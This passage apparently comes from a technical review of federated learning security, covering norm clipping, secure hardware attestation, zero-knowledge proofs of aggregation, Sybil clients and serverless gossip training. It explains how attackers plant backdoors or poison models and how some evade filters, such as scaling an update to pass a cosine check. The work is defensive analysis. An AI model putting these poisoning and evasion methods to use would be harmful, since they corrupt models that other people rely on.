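| Counting one upload too many times | Yes, if the program or the key service limits its use |
| Leaving out some clients' uploads | No, because the operator controls the storage |
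| Adding Sybils | No, although the program clips each one |
| Publishing a different model | Only if the TEE signs its result and clients check the signature |

Google's programs can load settings from the operator while running, and the public log doesn't show those settings. Cheu and colleagues deliberately leave the clipping bounds out of the access policy, because their privacy guarantee holds for any bound as long as the noise matches it. But to be sure that no bank can exceed the clipping bound M, a group of competing banks would have to see M in the published program, or at least a maximum that the program enforces.

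Daly and colleagues don't describe a signature that would let phones check the finished model, understandably, since they promise to protect the privacy of the training data and not to prove where a model came from. Clients who worry about a planted backdoor would need that proof as well as privacy.

### Restoring an old state

A TEE loses its memory if it crashes. To recover, a program can encrypt its state and save it outside the TEE, a technique called sealing. Encryption stops the operator from reading or editing the saved state, but the operator can still restore an old copy (a rollback attack) or start several programs from the same copy (a forking attack).

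Either attack can defeat the noise that protects clients. If the operator runs the same round 100 times with fresh noise and averages the results, the noise shrinks to a tenth. Reusing the same noise would not help, because the operator could run the round once with a particular client and once without, then subtract the results to get that client's clipped update.

Rollback also weakens integrity, because an operator who could repeat a round with different groups of clients could keep whichever result it preferred. The program would still enforce M in every run.

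Google's key service keeps its records in the memory of several TEEs, which use the Raft protocol to agree on a single history. The same memory holds the decryption keys, so restarting every TEE to erase the records would also make the uploads unreadable. In an example from Daly and colleagues, a program saves its state after every round and releases a model every ten rounds. If it crashes during round 206, a replacement can resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. It can't go back further, because it would then release the model from round 200 a second time, possibly with different noise.

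Takagi and Hasegawa see drawbacks in copying state across several TEEs. The software is complex and hard to verify, and researchers have found bugs in some of these systems. State held only in memory is also lost if most of the TEEs crash together. Takagi and Hasegawa instead use a single TEE that doesn't have to store state between rounds, and they have clients check the state it receives.

In each round, the server gives the TEE the saved state, and a random group of clients audits it. If the audit succeeds, the TEE issues a proof that the state is current and that the server followed the protocol. The TEE can finish combining the updates only after clients verify this proof. If the server supplies an old state, the check should fail and the round stops.

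The auditors have to be chosen at random because a server that chose them could pick its own Sybils. Suppose, as a simplification, that a forged proof needs the approval of eight randomly chosen auditors. If a tenth of all clients are corrupt, the chance that all eight auditors are corrupt is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. Takagi and Hasegawa give the same figure as an example of their failure rate, although their protocol also has to handle phones that disconnect. If nine-tenths of the clients were Sybils, the forgery here would succeed 43% of the time. Random auditing therefore depends on some limit on fake clients, as norm clipping does.

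The extra work for each client is small and doesn't grow with the number of clients, so the method is attractive to an operator that has only one suitable machine, unlike Google, which can afford a cluster.

### Trusting the manufacturer

Clients believe an attestation report because the manufacturer vouches for the key that signed it. A manufacturer that endorsed a false key could make any program look like the published one. Cheu and colleagues assume that the manufacturer and the service provider are independent and don't collude. Two-server protocols rely on a similar assumption about their operators. Cryptographic proofs of the server's work can avoid the need to trust a manufacturer.

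Eichner and colleagues argue that a privacy breach would require two failures, one in the hardware and one in the operator's organisation. This is an improvement on trusting the operator alone, but the failures may not be independent, because whoever runs the data centre has physical access to the processors. Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model. They consider these attacks very sophisticated and know of no mitigation.

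### What leaks from a TEE

Isolation hides the contents of memory, but the operator may still be able to observe how long a program takes, how large its encrypted messages are, and which parts of memory it uses. If these depend on secret data, they form a side channel.

In *SNPeek*, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025) say that existing side-channel countermeasures either work only for particular applications or are too slow for practical use. The SNPeek toolkit estimates leakage from real workloads on production AMD hardware, so that developers can find where they need protection. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) study the same problem on Intel TDX. They warn that most deployments exclude these side channels from their threat model, which leaves application developers to deal with them.

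Google's systems are among those deployments. Albert Cheu, who worked on both side-channel papers, also led the paper on Google's analytics system. He and his coauthors acknowledge in that paper that the system doesn't yet protect against such leaks.

Eichner and colleagues say it is especially important to keep the TEE's private keys and the random noise secret. Anyone who learned the noise could subtract it from the result. Randomising the program's memory accesses would hide one kind of trace but slow the program considerably.

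Clipping can itself create a small side channel. If a program rescales only the updates whose norms exceed M, its running time may reveal which updates it rescaled. The program can avoid this by dividing every update, even when the divisor is 1.

### When the report comes from another machine

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported that attackers could redirect connections that clients believed they had verified. It listed Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp among the affected products. The underlying research covers attested TLS, which adds an attestation report to the protocol that encrypts most web traffic.

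In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) analyse connections in which the attestation report replaces the server's usual certificate. A client can then confirm that a server runs the right code, but not that it is the server the client meant to reach, so an attacker can divert the connection to a different machine.

A separate study examined relay attacks, in which a client accepts a genuine report from one machine while communicating with another. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the IETF, summarises the results. The researchers used a formal verification tool to test seven ways of tying a report to a connection during the opening handshake, and none prevented the attack. These methods fail because the server sends its report before the two sides have derived the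 key that will encrypt the client's data, so the report can't authenticate that key.

The attack is difficult to carry out. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697*, a public vulnerability record, an attacker must first extract a temporary private key from the genuine machine, for example through physical access or a side channel. A malicious operator could do that more easily than a stranger on the internet. The draft adds that poor random-number generation could also expose the key.

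Phones in Google's system protect their uploads by encrypting them with a key from the key service, rather than relying on an attested TLS connection. Relaying the attestation report therefore wouldn't let an attacker decrypt the uploads, though extracting the service's private key would. Google's root and worker TEEs check attestation while opening connections to one another, but they use a different protocol, so the TLS results don't directly apply to them.

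Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replies that the flaw lies in one way of building a connection, not in the hardware or in attestation itself. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, as an executive at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software. But the distinction is sound, and the draft itself recommends moving attestation to after the handshake, when the session key exists. Privasys, one of the affected vendors, made that change in September 2026. Van Lare prefers to attest each TEE first, give it a secret only if it passes, and build the connection from that secret.

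*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes TLSLatch, a system for protecting existing services without rewriting them. TLSLatch attests that the server's temporary key material came from inside the protected machine, and it holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) instead proves which organisation owns the machine, so a client can insist on an organisation it trusts to prevent physical tampering. This would help hospitals that trust a cloud company's data centres but not the networks in between. It would help much less if a client suspects the organisation running the server.

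## Can participants check the server, or do without it?

Clients who don't trust the organisation running the server can ask it for a mathematical proof that it combined their updates correctly. Unlike an attestation report, such a proof doesn't require trust in a hardware manufacturer. It can cover the clipping but can't show that the clients in the round are real. Participants can also train without a server, exchanging models directly and clipping what they receive.

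### Proving the sum

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *zkFL*, have the server prove in every round that it added the updates correctly. The proof relies on commitments. To commit to a number x, a client picks a random number o and publishes

c = x·G + o·H

where G and H are public points on an elliptic curve. Nobody can work out x from c, and the client can't later claim that it committed to a different number. Commitments also add up, so the sum of a commitment to 2 and a commitment to 3 is a commitment to 5.

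Each client signs commitments to its update and sends them to the server with the update and the random numbers used to make the commitments. The server publishes the sum of the updates and a zero-knowledge proof that the commitments match the updates, that the clients signed the commitments, and that the sum is correct. If the server dropped or replaced one of these updates, the proof would fail.

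The proof doesn't cover any defence. If the attacker in the running example signs a commitment to (1, 20), the server can truthfully prove that the ten updates add up to (10, 20), and the model receives the whole backdoor.

The method is also slow. For an image classifier with 23.5 million parameters, generating the proof took 55 minutes and checking it took about half as long. In a second version, the computers that maintain a blockchain check the proof, and clients only look up a short record of the result. They have to wait until that record is final, which takes about 15 minutes on Ethereum and an hour on Bitcoin. (For a plain sum there is a simpler option. The server could publish the total of the random numbers for each parameter, and anyone could compare the result with the sum of the commitments.)

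### Proving a defence

The protocol by Lesaignoux and colleagues also proves that the server filtered the updates as agreed. A round has four steps:

1. Each client divides its update by its norm to get a vector of length 1. It commits to every entry of that vector and to the original norm, signs the commitments together with the round number, and posts them on a bulletin board, a public record that nobody can edit. The server also receives the values behind the commitments.
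2. The server adds up the normalised updates to get a reference direction. It computes the cosine similarity between each update and the reference, and proves that the values it used follow from the clients' commitments.
3. For each client, the server commits to a 1 if the similarity reaches a public threshold and to a 0 if it doesn't. It proves that every choice is correct.
4. The server multiplies each normalised update by its original norm and by its 1 or 0, adds up the results, and divides by the number of clients it included. It proves the sum and the division, and reveals only the average.

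Divisions and square roots are hard to prove, so the server avoids them in step 3 by squaring. Write r for the reference, û for a client's normalised update and t for the threshold. The server includes the client if

(r · û)² ≥ t² × ‖r‖² and r · û ≥ 0

Without the second condition, an update pointing in exactly the opposite direction would pass, because squaring removes the minus sign.

The proofs don't reveal which clients the server excluded, or even how many. This makes it harder for attackers to learn from rejections how much they can manipulate an update without having it excluded. In an optional version, the server gives each included update a weight of 1/(1 − similarity), so updates closer to the reference count for more.

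Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the basic version of the filter, with a fixed threshold and equal weights, against six attacks by 10% to 40% of the clients. On handwritten characters, accuracy was typically 81% to 83%, compared with 83.1% for plain averaging without an attack. Averaged over three datasets, the filter lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 2.8 for the coordinate-wise median and 4.1 for Krum, even though Krum was given the true number of attackers. The new filter performed about as well as the median in these tests, but has the advantage that the server can efficiently prove it applied the filter correctly.

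The experiments used at most 50 clients and did not test backdoor attacks. The missing backdoor test matters because the filter checks only an update's direction, and step 4 restores its original length. In the running example, an attacker could pass this filter, like FLAME's, by sending (100, 20) instead of (1, 20). The similarity is then 0.98, well above the threshold of 0.903 that Lesaignoux and colleagues used in their timing tests. Since no clipping follows, the average becomes (10.9, 2) and the backdoor parameter moves by the full 2, yet the server can still supply a valid proof that it followed the rules.

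The table gives estimated times for one round on a large cloud machine. The last column covers an optional check in which clients prove that their normalised updates have the right length.

| Parameters | Clients | Generating the server's proof | Checking it | Checking the clients' length proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 1.8 minutes | 9 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 1 million | 100 | 2.5 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
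| 100,000 | 1,000 | 6 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 14 minutes | 28 minutes |

These times come from a calculator for cryptographic operations, not from running the protocol at these sizes. Storage could be a bigger problem. A commitment on a typical curve takes 33 bytes, so 1,000 clients each committing to a million parameters would post 33 GB per round. The protocol suits a group of hospitals much better than a large population of phones. Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest medical imaging, where collecting the scans takes far longer than a round of proofs.

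The commitments and proofs hide updates from the public, but the server still receives every update in the clear, a problem Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately leave aside. Clients no longer have to trust the server to calculate correctly, but they still have to trust it to keep their updates confidential.

*PRoVeFL* addresses both kinds of trust by using several servers. Clients encrypt their updates and multiply them by a secret number that the servers generated together. The servers can then decrypt intermediate values without seeing the originals, and can still compare them because multiplying every value by the same positive number preserves their order. *PRoVeFL* supports norm clipping, Krum and the trimmed mean, and lets clients check that the servers applied the rule. Both privacy and verification require at least one honest server, so clients again have to find an operator that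 won't collude with the others.

### What a proof of clipping would have to show

Lesaignoux and colleagues don't offer a proof of norm clipping, but their ingredients are nearly enough for one. If an update has norm ℓ and normalised form û, then

clip(u) = min(ℓ, M) × û

The client has already committed to both ℓ and û. The server would replace ℓ with the smaller of ℓ and M, which I will call m here only as a symbol for the clipped norm, and would have to prove three things:

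1. Every û has length 1.
2. For every client, either ℓ is between 0 and M and m = ℓ, or ℓ is greater than M and m = M.
3. The published average is the sum of all the vectors m × û, divided by the number of submissions on the board.

The first condition needs the clients' length proofs from the last column of the table. If the server checked the lengths privately, it could help an attacker by accepting a û of length 10, which would enter the sum at length 20 when M = 2. Rounding makes the check slightly inexact, but with a million parameters and 24 binary digits of precision, an update could exceed M by only about 0.003%.

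The second condition has the same either-or form as the proof that the server included the right clients. The lower limit of 0 is necessary because a client that committed to a norm of −100 would otherwise count as below M, and its update would enter the sum at length 100.

The third condition is simpler than in the original protocol because clipping excludes nobody and the divisor is public. The server wouldn't need the similarity proof. But if the clipping supported a privacy guarantee, the server would also have to prove that it had drawn the noise at random and added the right amount.

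If all three conditions held, a server couldn't secretly clip one client at 15 and everybody else at 2. The simple test a client can run in the plain design failed to catch such unequal clipping.

### Updates that never reach the board

The guarantee covers only the valid submissions on the board when the round closes. If the server runs the board, it can keep a client's update out by refusing it or closing the round early, and its proof will still be valid for the updates on the board.

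A client can at least check that its own commitments were posted. If they were posted before the deadline, the server must include the client's update in its calculation. In plain averaging, no client can confirm that its update was included. But a client whose submission is missing may struggle to convince anyone else that it posted in time. An independently run board would help, and Lesaignoux and colleagues give a blockchain as an example.

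The server may also decide which participants to invite to each training round. A bank that runs the server, always invites itself and rarely invites a competitor can clip every update correctly and still produce a model that suits its own customers.

### Fake clients within the bound

Sybils are a more serious problem, because they can defeat a bound that the server enforces perfectly. Suppose a round has h honest clients and the server adds s fake ones. Every update has norm at most M, so

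length of the fake clients' part ≤ sM/(h + s)

This limit is fM/n with f = s and n = h + s. As s grows, the limit approaches M, and the honest clients' share of the average approaches zero.

In the running example, M is 2 and nine honest clients send (1, 0). If one fake client sends (0, 2), the backdoor parameter moves by 0.2. With nine fake clients it moves by 1.0, and with 81 it moves by 1.8, almost as much as the change of 2 that the attacker achieved without clipping. Fake clients can also cancel the honest updates. If nine of them send (−1, 1.73), which has norm 2, the average is (0, 0.87). The model then learns nothing from the honest clients, yet the result would still come with a valid proof of clipping.

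Outsiders can create fake clients too. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, point out that one computer can imitate many Android phones with free software, while taking over real phones is expensive. Their fake clients need no training data. The attacker chooses a model that performs badly, such as one with random parameters, and in every round each fake client sends

λ × (bad model − current model)

where λ is a large number. Clipping removes the effect of λ, but the updates keep pointing towards the same bad model, so their effects accumulate over many rounds. Cao and Gong report that the attack still significantly reduced accuracy when the server clipped norms. Against the trimmed mean, fake clients amounting to 10% of the total cut accuracy by 32% on a dataset of shopping records. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) likewise found that a defence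 based on normalising updates had limited effect on its own fake-client attack.

A malicious server can do all this more easily than an outsider if it controls enrolment. Signatures alone don't prevent it, because the server can generate as many keys as it likes. Clients need an independent party to decide who gets a key. Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest group signatures, which show that some member of a group signed a message without revealing which one. A variant also exposes a member who signs twice in the same round. But if the server manages the group, it can enrol its Sybils as members.

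Ten hospitals that know one another can agree on a list of ten keys. This fixes n at ten, and f can't exceed the number of dishonest hospitals. Millions of phone owners can't agree on such a list, so they depend on whoever checks that each key belongs to a separate person or device.

Random selection prevents the server from concentrating its Sybils in one round. In the blockchain version of zkFL, Wang and colleagues choose clients with verifiable random functions, which produce random numbers that others can check. The clients must register their keys before anyone knows the random input, or an attacker could generate keys until some were selected.

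Suppose 1,000 of a million registered phones are Sybils and each round has 100 clients. If the server chooses the clients freely, it can fill a round with Sybils, and their contribution to the average can be as large as M. With random selection, about 90% of rounds contain no Sybils, and most of the others contain one, which can contribute at most 0.01M. But if the server registers nine million Sybils alongside a million real phones, about 90% of the clients in a random round will be Sybils. Random selection gives Sybils roughly the same share of a round as they have of the registered population, so it works only if identity checks keep that share small.

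### Clipping without a server

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, remove the server altogether. Each participant keeps its own copy of the model, trains it locally, and exchanges the result with its neighbours in a network. It then moves its model towards theirs, but limits how far each neighbour can pull it:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + the sum over neighbours j of Wᵢⱼ × clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τᵢ)

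Here xᵢ is participant i's model after local training, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight participant i gives neighbour j. The clip function is the same as before, with τᵢ as the bound. Participant i also gives its own model some weight, and its weights add up to 1.

Suppose a participant's model is (1, 0), it gives a weight of ¼ to itself and to each of three neighbours, and τ is 1. Two honest neighbours send (1.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.2), and an attacker sends (1, 20). The honest neighbours' differences from the participant's model are shorter than τ, so clipping leaves them unchanged. It shrinks the attacker's difference from (0, 20) to (0, 1). The new model is (1, 0.3), and the attacker contributes 0.25 to the second entry, compared with 5 without clipping.

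If a participant's malicious neighbours have a total weight of δᵢ, they can move its model by at most δᵢτᵢ in one exchange, by the same reasoning that gives fM/n. But here the participant does its own clipping, so the party that enforces the rule is also the party it protects. A malicious participant can skip the clipping, but honest neighbours will still clip the model it sends them.

Attackers' direct influence depends on their connections to honest participants, not on their number alone. A thousand fake participants (Sybils) have no direct influence if no honest participant accepts them as neighbours, while one attacker connected to everybody can do a lot of harm. Choosing neighbours carefully therefore helps, but He and colleagues treat Sybils as a separate problem that may require blockchains or proof that each participant is a real person.

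### When the guarantee holds

The honest participants must remain connected to one another without the attackers, and any two honest neighbours must give each other equal weight. The proof also assumes limits on the randomness of training and on how much participants' data differ. Let δ be the largest total weight that malicious neighbours have at any honest participant, and let γ measure how quickly information spreads among the honest participants, from 0 if their network is disconnected to 1 if they are all directly connected. The guarantee also requires δ to be at most a constant times γ².

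Training then brings the honest participants' models together and approaches a point where further training no longer improves their average. It may stop short of that point by an error proportional to δζ²/γ², where ζ² measures how much the participants' data differ. In one example from He and colleagues, the guarantee covers γ = 0.35 with attackers holding 10% of the weight.

Weak connections are a fundamental problem, and He and colleagues prove it with a simple example. Two large groups, A and B, have a single link between them, and an attacker has a link to each group. Everybody in A holds the number 0, and the participants want to find the average. Consider two cases:

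- Everybody in B also holds 0, while the attacker pretends to be a large group whose members all hold 1. The correct average is 0.
- Everybody in B holds 1, while the attacker pretends to be a group whose members all hold 0. The correct average is 0.5.

In both cases, A sees one group of zeros and one group of ones, and can't tell which is real. Any method must therefore give a substantially wrong answer in at least one case, even though the attacker controls only two links. The attacker's imaginary group consists of Sybils, so identity checks would help here too.

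In an experiment without attackers, one group trained on the digits 0 to 4 and another on 5 to 9, with a single link between them. Three other robust rules reached only about 50% accuracy, because each group treated the other's model as an outlier and ignored it. ClippedGossip came close to the accuracy of ordinary averaging, because it shortens an unusual contribution instead of discarding it. To strengthen a weak network, He and colleagues recommend adding a few random links.

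Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* that participants can't use the formula for τ, because it requires them to know which of their neighbours are honest. In their experiments, He et al. instead used a rule based on the distances to a participant's closest neighbours, and it worked well. Gaucher et al. derive rules that participants can compute, but they analyse them only for averaging fixed values, not for training a model.

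### What the neighbours can see

In ClippedGossip, participants read their neighbours' models, so no single server has to read every update. In a fully connected network, every participant receives all the others' models. A participant who knows your mixing weights and clipping radius can then recompute your model before local training, subtract it from the one you send next, and obtain your latest update. With fewer links, fewer participants see your model, but γ tends to be smaller, which weakens the defence. Masks like those in secure aggregation don't solve this, because a participant has to know the difference between two models to clip it.

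He and colleagues conclude that training can do without a trusted server "without significant slowdowns", measured by the number of training steps in a fully connected network. This measure does not include the added communication: with 1,000 participants, each would have to send its model to 999 others in every step.

Some serverless protocols do hide the updates. *PRoVeFL* describes one by Franzese and colleagues, in which participants use secure multi-party computation to apply a defence together without revealing their inputs. According to the paper's comparison, this protocol provides privacy, robustness and verification even when some participants are malicious, but is impractical for large-scale training. It best suits a small group of organisations, as does the arrangement in which every competing bank runs one of the servers.

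## How much protection does an enforced bound give?

Proofs, second operators and secure hardware all add overhead, which is justified only if clipping works well when applied correctly. In the experiments described here, every update stays within the bound, so the results show the most that enforcement could achieve.

### The first tests

In 2019, Sun and colleagues trained a model to recognise digits from 3,383 writers, each acting as a client with about 100 images. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain writers' 7s as 1s. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled 7s from the same writers, so their training worked against the backdoor.

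A bound of 3 stopped the attack by itself, but a bound of 5 did not, even though the difference in the attacker's influence was small. With one malicious client among the 30 in each round, the attacker could move the average by about 0.1 per round under the bound of 3 and 0.17 under the bound of 5. Adding a little noise to the bound of 5 also helped. Attackers did worse when they appeared less often, and their success declined once they made up less than 1% of clients. A backdoor covering 50 writers was harder to plant than one covering ten.

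In 2020, Naseri and colleagues repeated the test with other backdoors and more kinds of data. In their digits experiment, the attacker turned one corner pixel white and labelled the image 0. Training lasted 300 rounds, again with one attacker in each. The table shows how often the backdoor worked.

| Task | M | No defence | Clipping | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3 | 88% | 7% | Not reported |
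| Digits | 5 | 88% | 37% | 16% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 90% | 26% | 14% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 15 | 95% | 43% | 35% |
| Next word in Reddit comments, three backdoors | 10 | 78–83% | 60–70% | 55–60% |

Naseri and colleagues highlight the 37% and 16% figures when they argue that full differential privacy, which cut the digits backdoor to 6%, defends better than clipping. That comparison understates how well clipping can work. With M at 3, clipping reduced the backdoor almost as much, and the model kept an accuracy of about 90% on ordinary digits, compared with 78% under differential privacy. Differential privacy also protects the clients' data.

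Clipping helped less when there were many attackers. In a test where half of the 100 clients were malicious and all took part in every round, the digits backdoor still worked 47% of the time with M set to 5.

### Attacks on the whole model

Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything, perhaps to harm a competitor. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that earlier research on these attacks assumed the attackers had implausible resources. In several papers, attackers control a quarter of all clients, which would mean 250 million phones for a keyboard app with a billion installations.

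Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker who can only feed false data to the app could realistically compromise at most 0.1% of clients. They estimate a maximum of 0.01% for an attacker who breaks into phones and sends arbitrary updates. The table shows the accuracy of plain averaging, without clipping, under these attacks.

| Task | No attack | False data from 0.1% of clients | Arbitrary updates from 0.01% |
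|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. This seems generous for the last column, since elsewhere they call a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a commercial service. The results are better evidence for clipping than for plain averaging. With simple defences, including norm clipping, attacks by up to 1% of clients reduce accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. When nobody attacked, clipping did not lower accuracy on the photographs, while Krum lowered it from 86.6% to 46.9%.

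They also observe that an insider at the company that makes the app could plausibly control a tenth or more of the clients. Such a person could probably control the server too, and clipping by that server would then offer no protection.

### Common and rare inputs

The early results suggested that a suitable bound could stop backdoors. But in *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Hongyi Wang and colleagues presented a backdoor attack that needed no scaling, because it targeted inputs that rarely occur in honest clients' data.

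In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) tested both common and rare targets to find out why the results disagreed. For digits, the common target was any 7, and the rare one was a European-style 7, which often has a bar through its stem. For photographs, the common target was green cars, and the rare one was Southwest Airlines planes, which don't appear in the original dataset. One client in each round was malicious, out of 30 for digits and 40 for photographs.

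| Attack | Common inputs | Rare inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no bound | Works, but fades within a few rounds | Works, and lasts at least 200 rounds for digits |
| One round, with a bound | Fails | Fails |
| Every round, with a bound | Stays below 10% | Reaches 50% after 75 rounds for digits and 500 for photographs |

The bound stopped every one-round attack tested, including three designed with the bound in mind. But an attacker who took part repeatedly could still plant a backdoor on rare inputs.

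Honest clients correct mistakes only on the kinds of data they have. In the running example from the first section, clipping lets the attacker add 0.2 to the backdoor parameter in each round. If honest training halves that parameter every round before the attacker adds to it, the parameter never rises above 0.4. If honest clients have no data that affects it, it grows by 0.2 a round and reaches 2 after ten rounds, which is the change the attacker achieved in a single round without clipping.

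A model also has to memorise some rare examples to work well for people with unusual data, and training doesn't separate the false ones from the real ones. Lycklama and colleagues tested an extreme case, images of random noise, and the model learned to label them as the attacker wished in fewer than 100 rounds. They also made common images rare by adding an artificial pattern, and the backdoor on those images succeeded despite the bound.

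Attackers didn't need to write their own updates to plant these backdoors. Running the normal training code on false data was at least half as effective against rare inputs as sending specially designed updates. Attested training code in secure hardware therefore wouldn't prevent these backdoors either, because a malicious client could still supply false data.

Naseri and colleagues' earlier result doesn't quite fit this finding. Their white pixel was also an artificial pattern, but a bound of 3 held the backdoor to 7%. A single pixel may be too faint for a model to learn quickly, though the difference could also come from the two teams' different models and attacks.

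### Too loose or too tight

Lycklama and colleagues also varied M for attacks on common inputs. The attacker again took part in every round.

| | Too tight | Stops the backdoor with little loss of accuracy | Too loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Photographs | 1.0 | 5.0 | 30 |

The tight bounds made honest clients shorten their updates so much that training slowed down, while the loose ones let the attacker plant the backdoor. Some bounds in between avoided both problems, but the right value depends on the model, the training settings and the clients' data. For example, a bound of 1.0 worked for digits but was too tight for photographs.

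The protection from a fixed bound also falls as honest updates get shorter during training. When Lycklama and colleagues set the bound M at 1.5 times the median update norm in each round, M ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 for digits. A fixed bound of 1.0 would have allowed malicious updates about four times as long as the lowest of those bounds.

Even a well-chosen bound failed against enough attackers. With the median-based bound, the common backdoor on digits hardly ever worked when two of the 30 clients were malicious, but it worked more than half the time when eight were. On photographs, it did not work more than half the time until 20 of the 40 clients were malicious.

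### Clipping before another defence

A server can clip updates and then combine them with a rule such as the trimmed mean or Krum instead of averaging them. Researchers often did this because it seemed to help in experiments, but *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proved that a fixed bound breaks these rules' theoretical guarantee.

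The guarantee limits how far a rule's result can be from the honest average. Suppose at most f of n clients are malicious. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for every group S of n − f updates,

‖F(u₁, …, uₙ) − ū‖² ≤ κ × the average of ‖uᵢ − ū‖² over S

where ū is the average of the updates in S. The honest clients form one such group. The result may therefore miss their average only to the extent that they disagree with one another, and if they all agree, it must match exactly.

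A fixed bound can violate this. Suppose M is 2 and all ten clients send (10, 0). The updates are identical, so the right-hand side is zero and the rule must return (10, 0). But clipping turns every update into (2, 0), so the rule returns (2, 0). No value of κ satisfies the condition, because κ multiplies zero.

The example contains no attacker, and the guarantee fails because clipping distorts honest updates. The theorem shows that a fixed bound can pull training away from the honest clients' objective by any amount if their updates are long enough. It doesn't show that a fixed bound lets attackers do more, because the malicious part of a plain average is still limited to fM/n.

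Allouah and colleagues solve this problem with Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC). In each round, the server shortens the k longest updates to the norm of the next longest, where

k = 2f(n − f)/n, rounded down

With ten clients and one attacker, k is 1 (1.8 rounded down). In the running example, the server shortens the attacker's update, (1, 20), to norm 1, the same norm as the honest updates. If everybody sends (10, 0), nothing changes.

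As long as fewer than half the clients are malicious, attackers can't raise this bound above the norm of the longest honest update. In that case k is at least f, so the k + 1 longest updates include at least one honest one, and the bound is the shortest norm among those k + 1. Allouah and colleagues prove that a rule with robustness κ keeps its guarantee when ARC is added, with κ at most tripling.

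The practical gain was much better than that factor of three suggests. In one experiment, 17 clients with widely differing data trained an image classifier, and one of the clients was malicious. Under the worst of five attacks, the coordinate-wise median reached 13.7% accuracy without clipping and 62.7% with ARC, compared with 70% for ordinary training without an attacker. When clients had similar data and few were malicious, ARC made little difference. It also stopped helping when training began from badly chosen parameters.

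In their tests, a fixed bound of M = 2 protected the model from clients that reversed the direction of their updates, but not from clients that trained on false labels.

ARC is harder to combine with hidden updates than a fixed bound is. The server can set ARC's bound only after ranking the norms of all the updates, so clients can't prove in advance that they comply. Allouah and colleagues assume a trusted server, which can measure the norms directly.

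### Results from 2025

*BackFed* gives a broader comparison, using the same settings for every defence. The attacker controlled 10% of the clients, far more than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones. In the repeated attacks, the server chose clients at random for 300 rounds, and malicious clients attacked whenever it chose them. The table shows how often the backdoors worked.

| Attack | Photographs, averaging | Photographs, clipping | Handwriting, averaging | Handwriting, clipping |
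|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, scaled updates | 99.4% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 0.5% |
| Repeated, fixed trigger | 58.2% | 48.9% | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Repeated, trigger split among attackers | 37.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Repeated, rare inputs | 46.6% | 46.8% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
| Repeated, optimised trigger (A3FL) | 96.9% | 90.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| Repeated, optimised trigger (IBA) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 98.0% |

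Clipping eliminated the one-round attack and barely affected most of the others. The attackers who repeated their attack trained on partly false data without scaling the result, so their updates were probably short enough that clipping left them unchanged.

With optimised triggers, attackers adjust the pattern they add to an image until the current model tends to misclassify it. On the photographs, such patterns worked up to 60% of the time before anyone had sent a malicious update. No limit on updates can prevent this, because the weakness is already in the honestly trained model.

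This also helps explain a result in *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The attack used one malicious client out of 100 and succeeded 100% of the time with M at 1.0 and 91% of the time with M at 0.1. The server chose ten clients per round and would have chosen the malicious one about five times during the attack. If it weighted clients equally, that client could have moved the model by only about 5 × 0.1/10 = 0.05 in total with M at 0.1, so much of the success may have come from the trigger itself.

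Other defences in *BackFed* also had weaknesses. Krum held the repeated fixed-trigger attack on photographs to a 5.1% success rate, but the one-round attack succeeded 75.8% of the time. Robust Learning Rate, which adjusts each parameter's learning rate according to whether clients agree on its direction, stopped four of the five repeated attacks on handwriting. But it cut the model's ordinary accuracy from 74.8% to 27.9%, while clipping cut it only to 73.3%.

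### Phones and hospitals

Under an enforced bound, no client can move an equally weighted average by more than M/n in a round, but the model can still end up with a backdoor. The bound's usefulness depends largely on how often an attacker participates.

Suppose an attacker controls a share p of all registered phones. If the server chooses phones at random, the attacker's expected push is at most pM per round, however many phones take part. If p is 0.01%, the attacker's expected total push over 10,000 rounds is at most M, the maximum length of one update before averaging.

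In rounds of 30 phones, this attacker would appear about once every 333 rounds, or 30 times in the whole run. Any one of those appearances could be enough to replace the model without clipping, but with it the attacker would need to appear far more often. Averaging one malicious phone per round, as in the tests by Lycklama and colleagues, would require 3.3% of all phones, or 33 million out of a billion. They consider such a lasting presence unlikely in practice, which seems right for phones.

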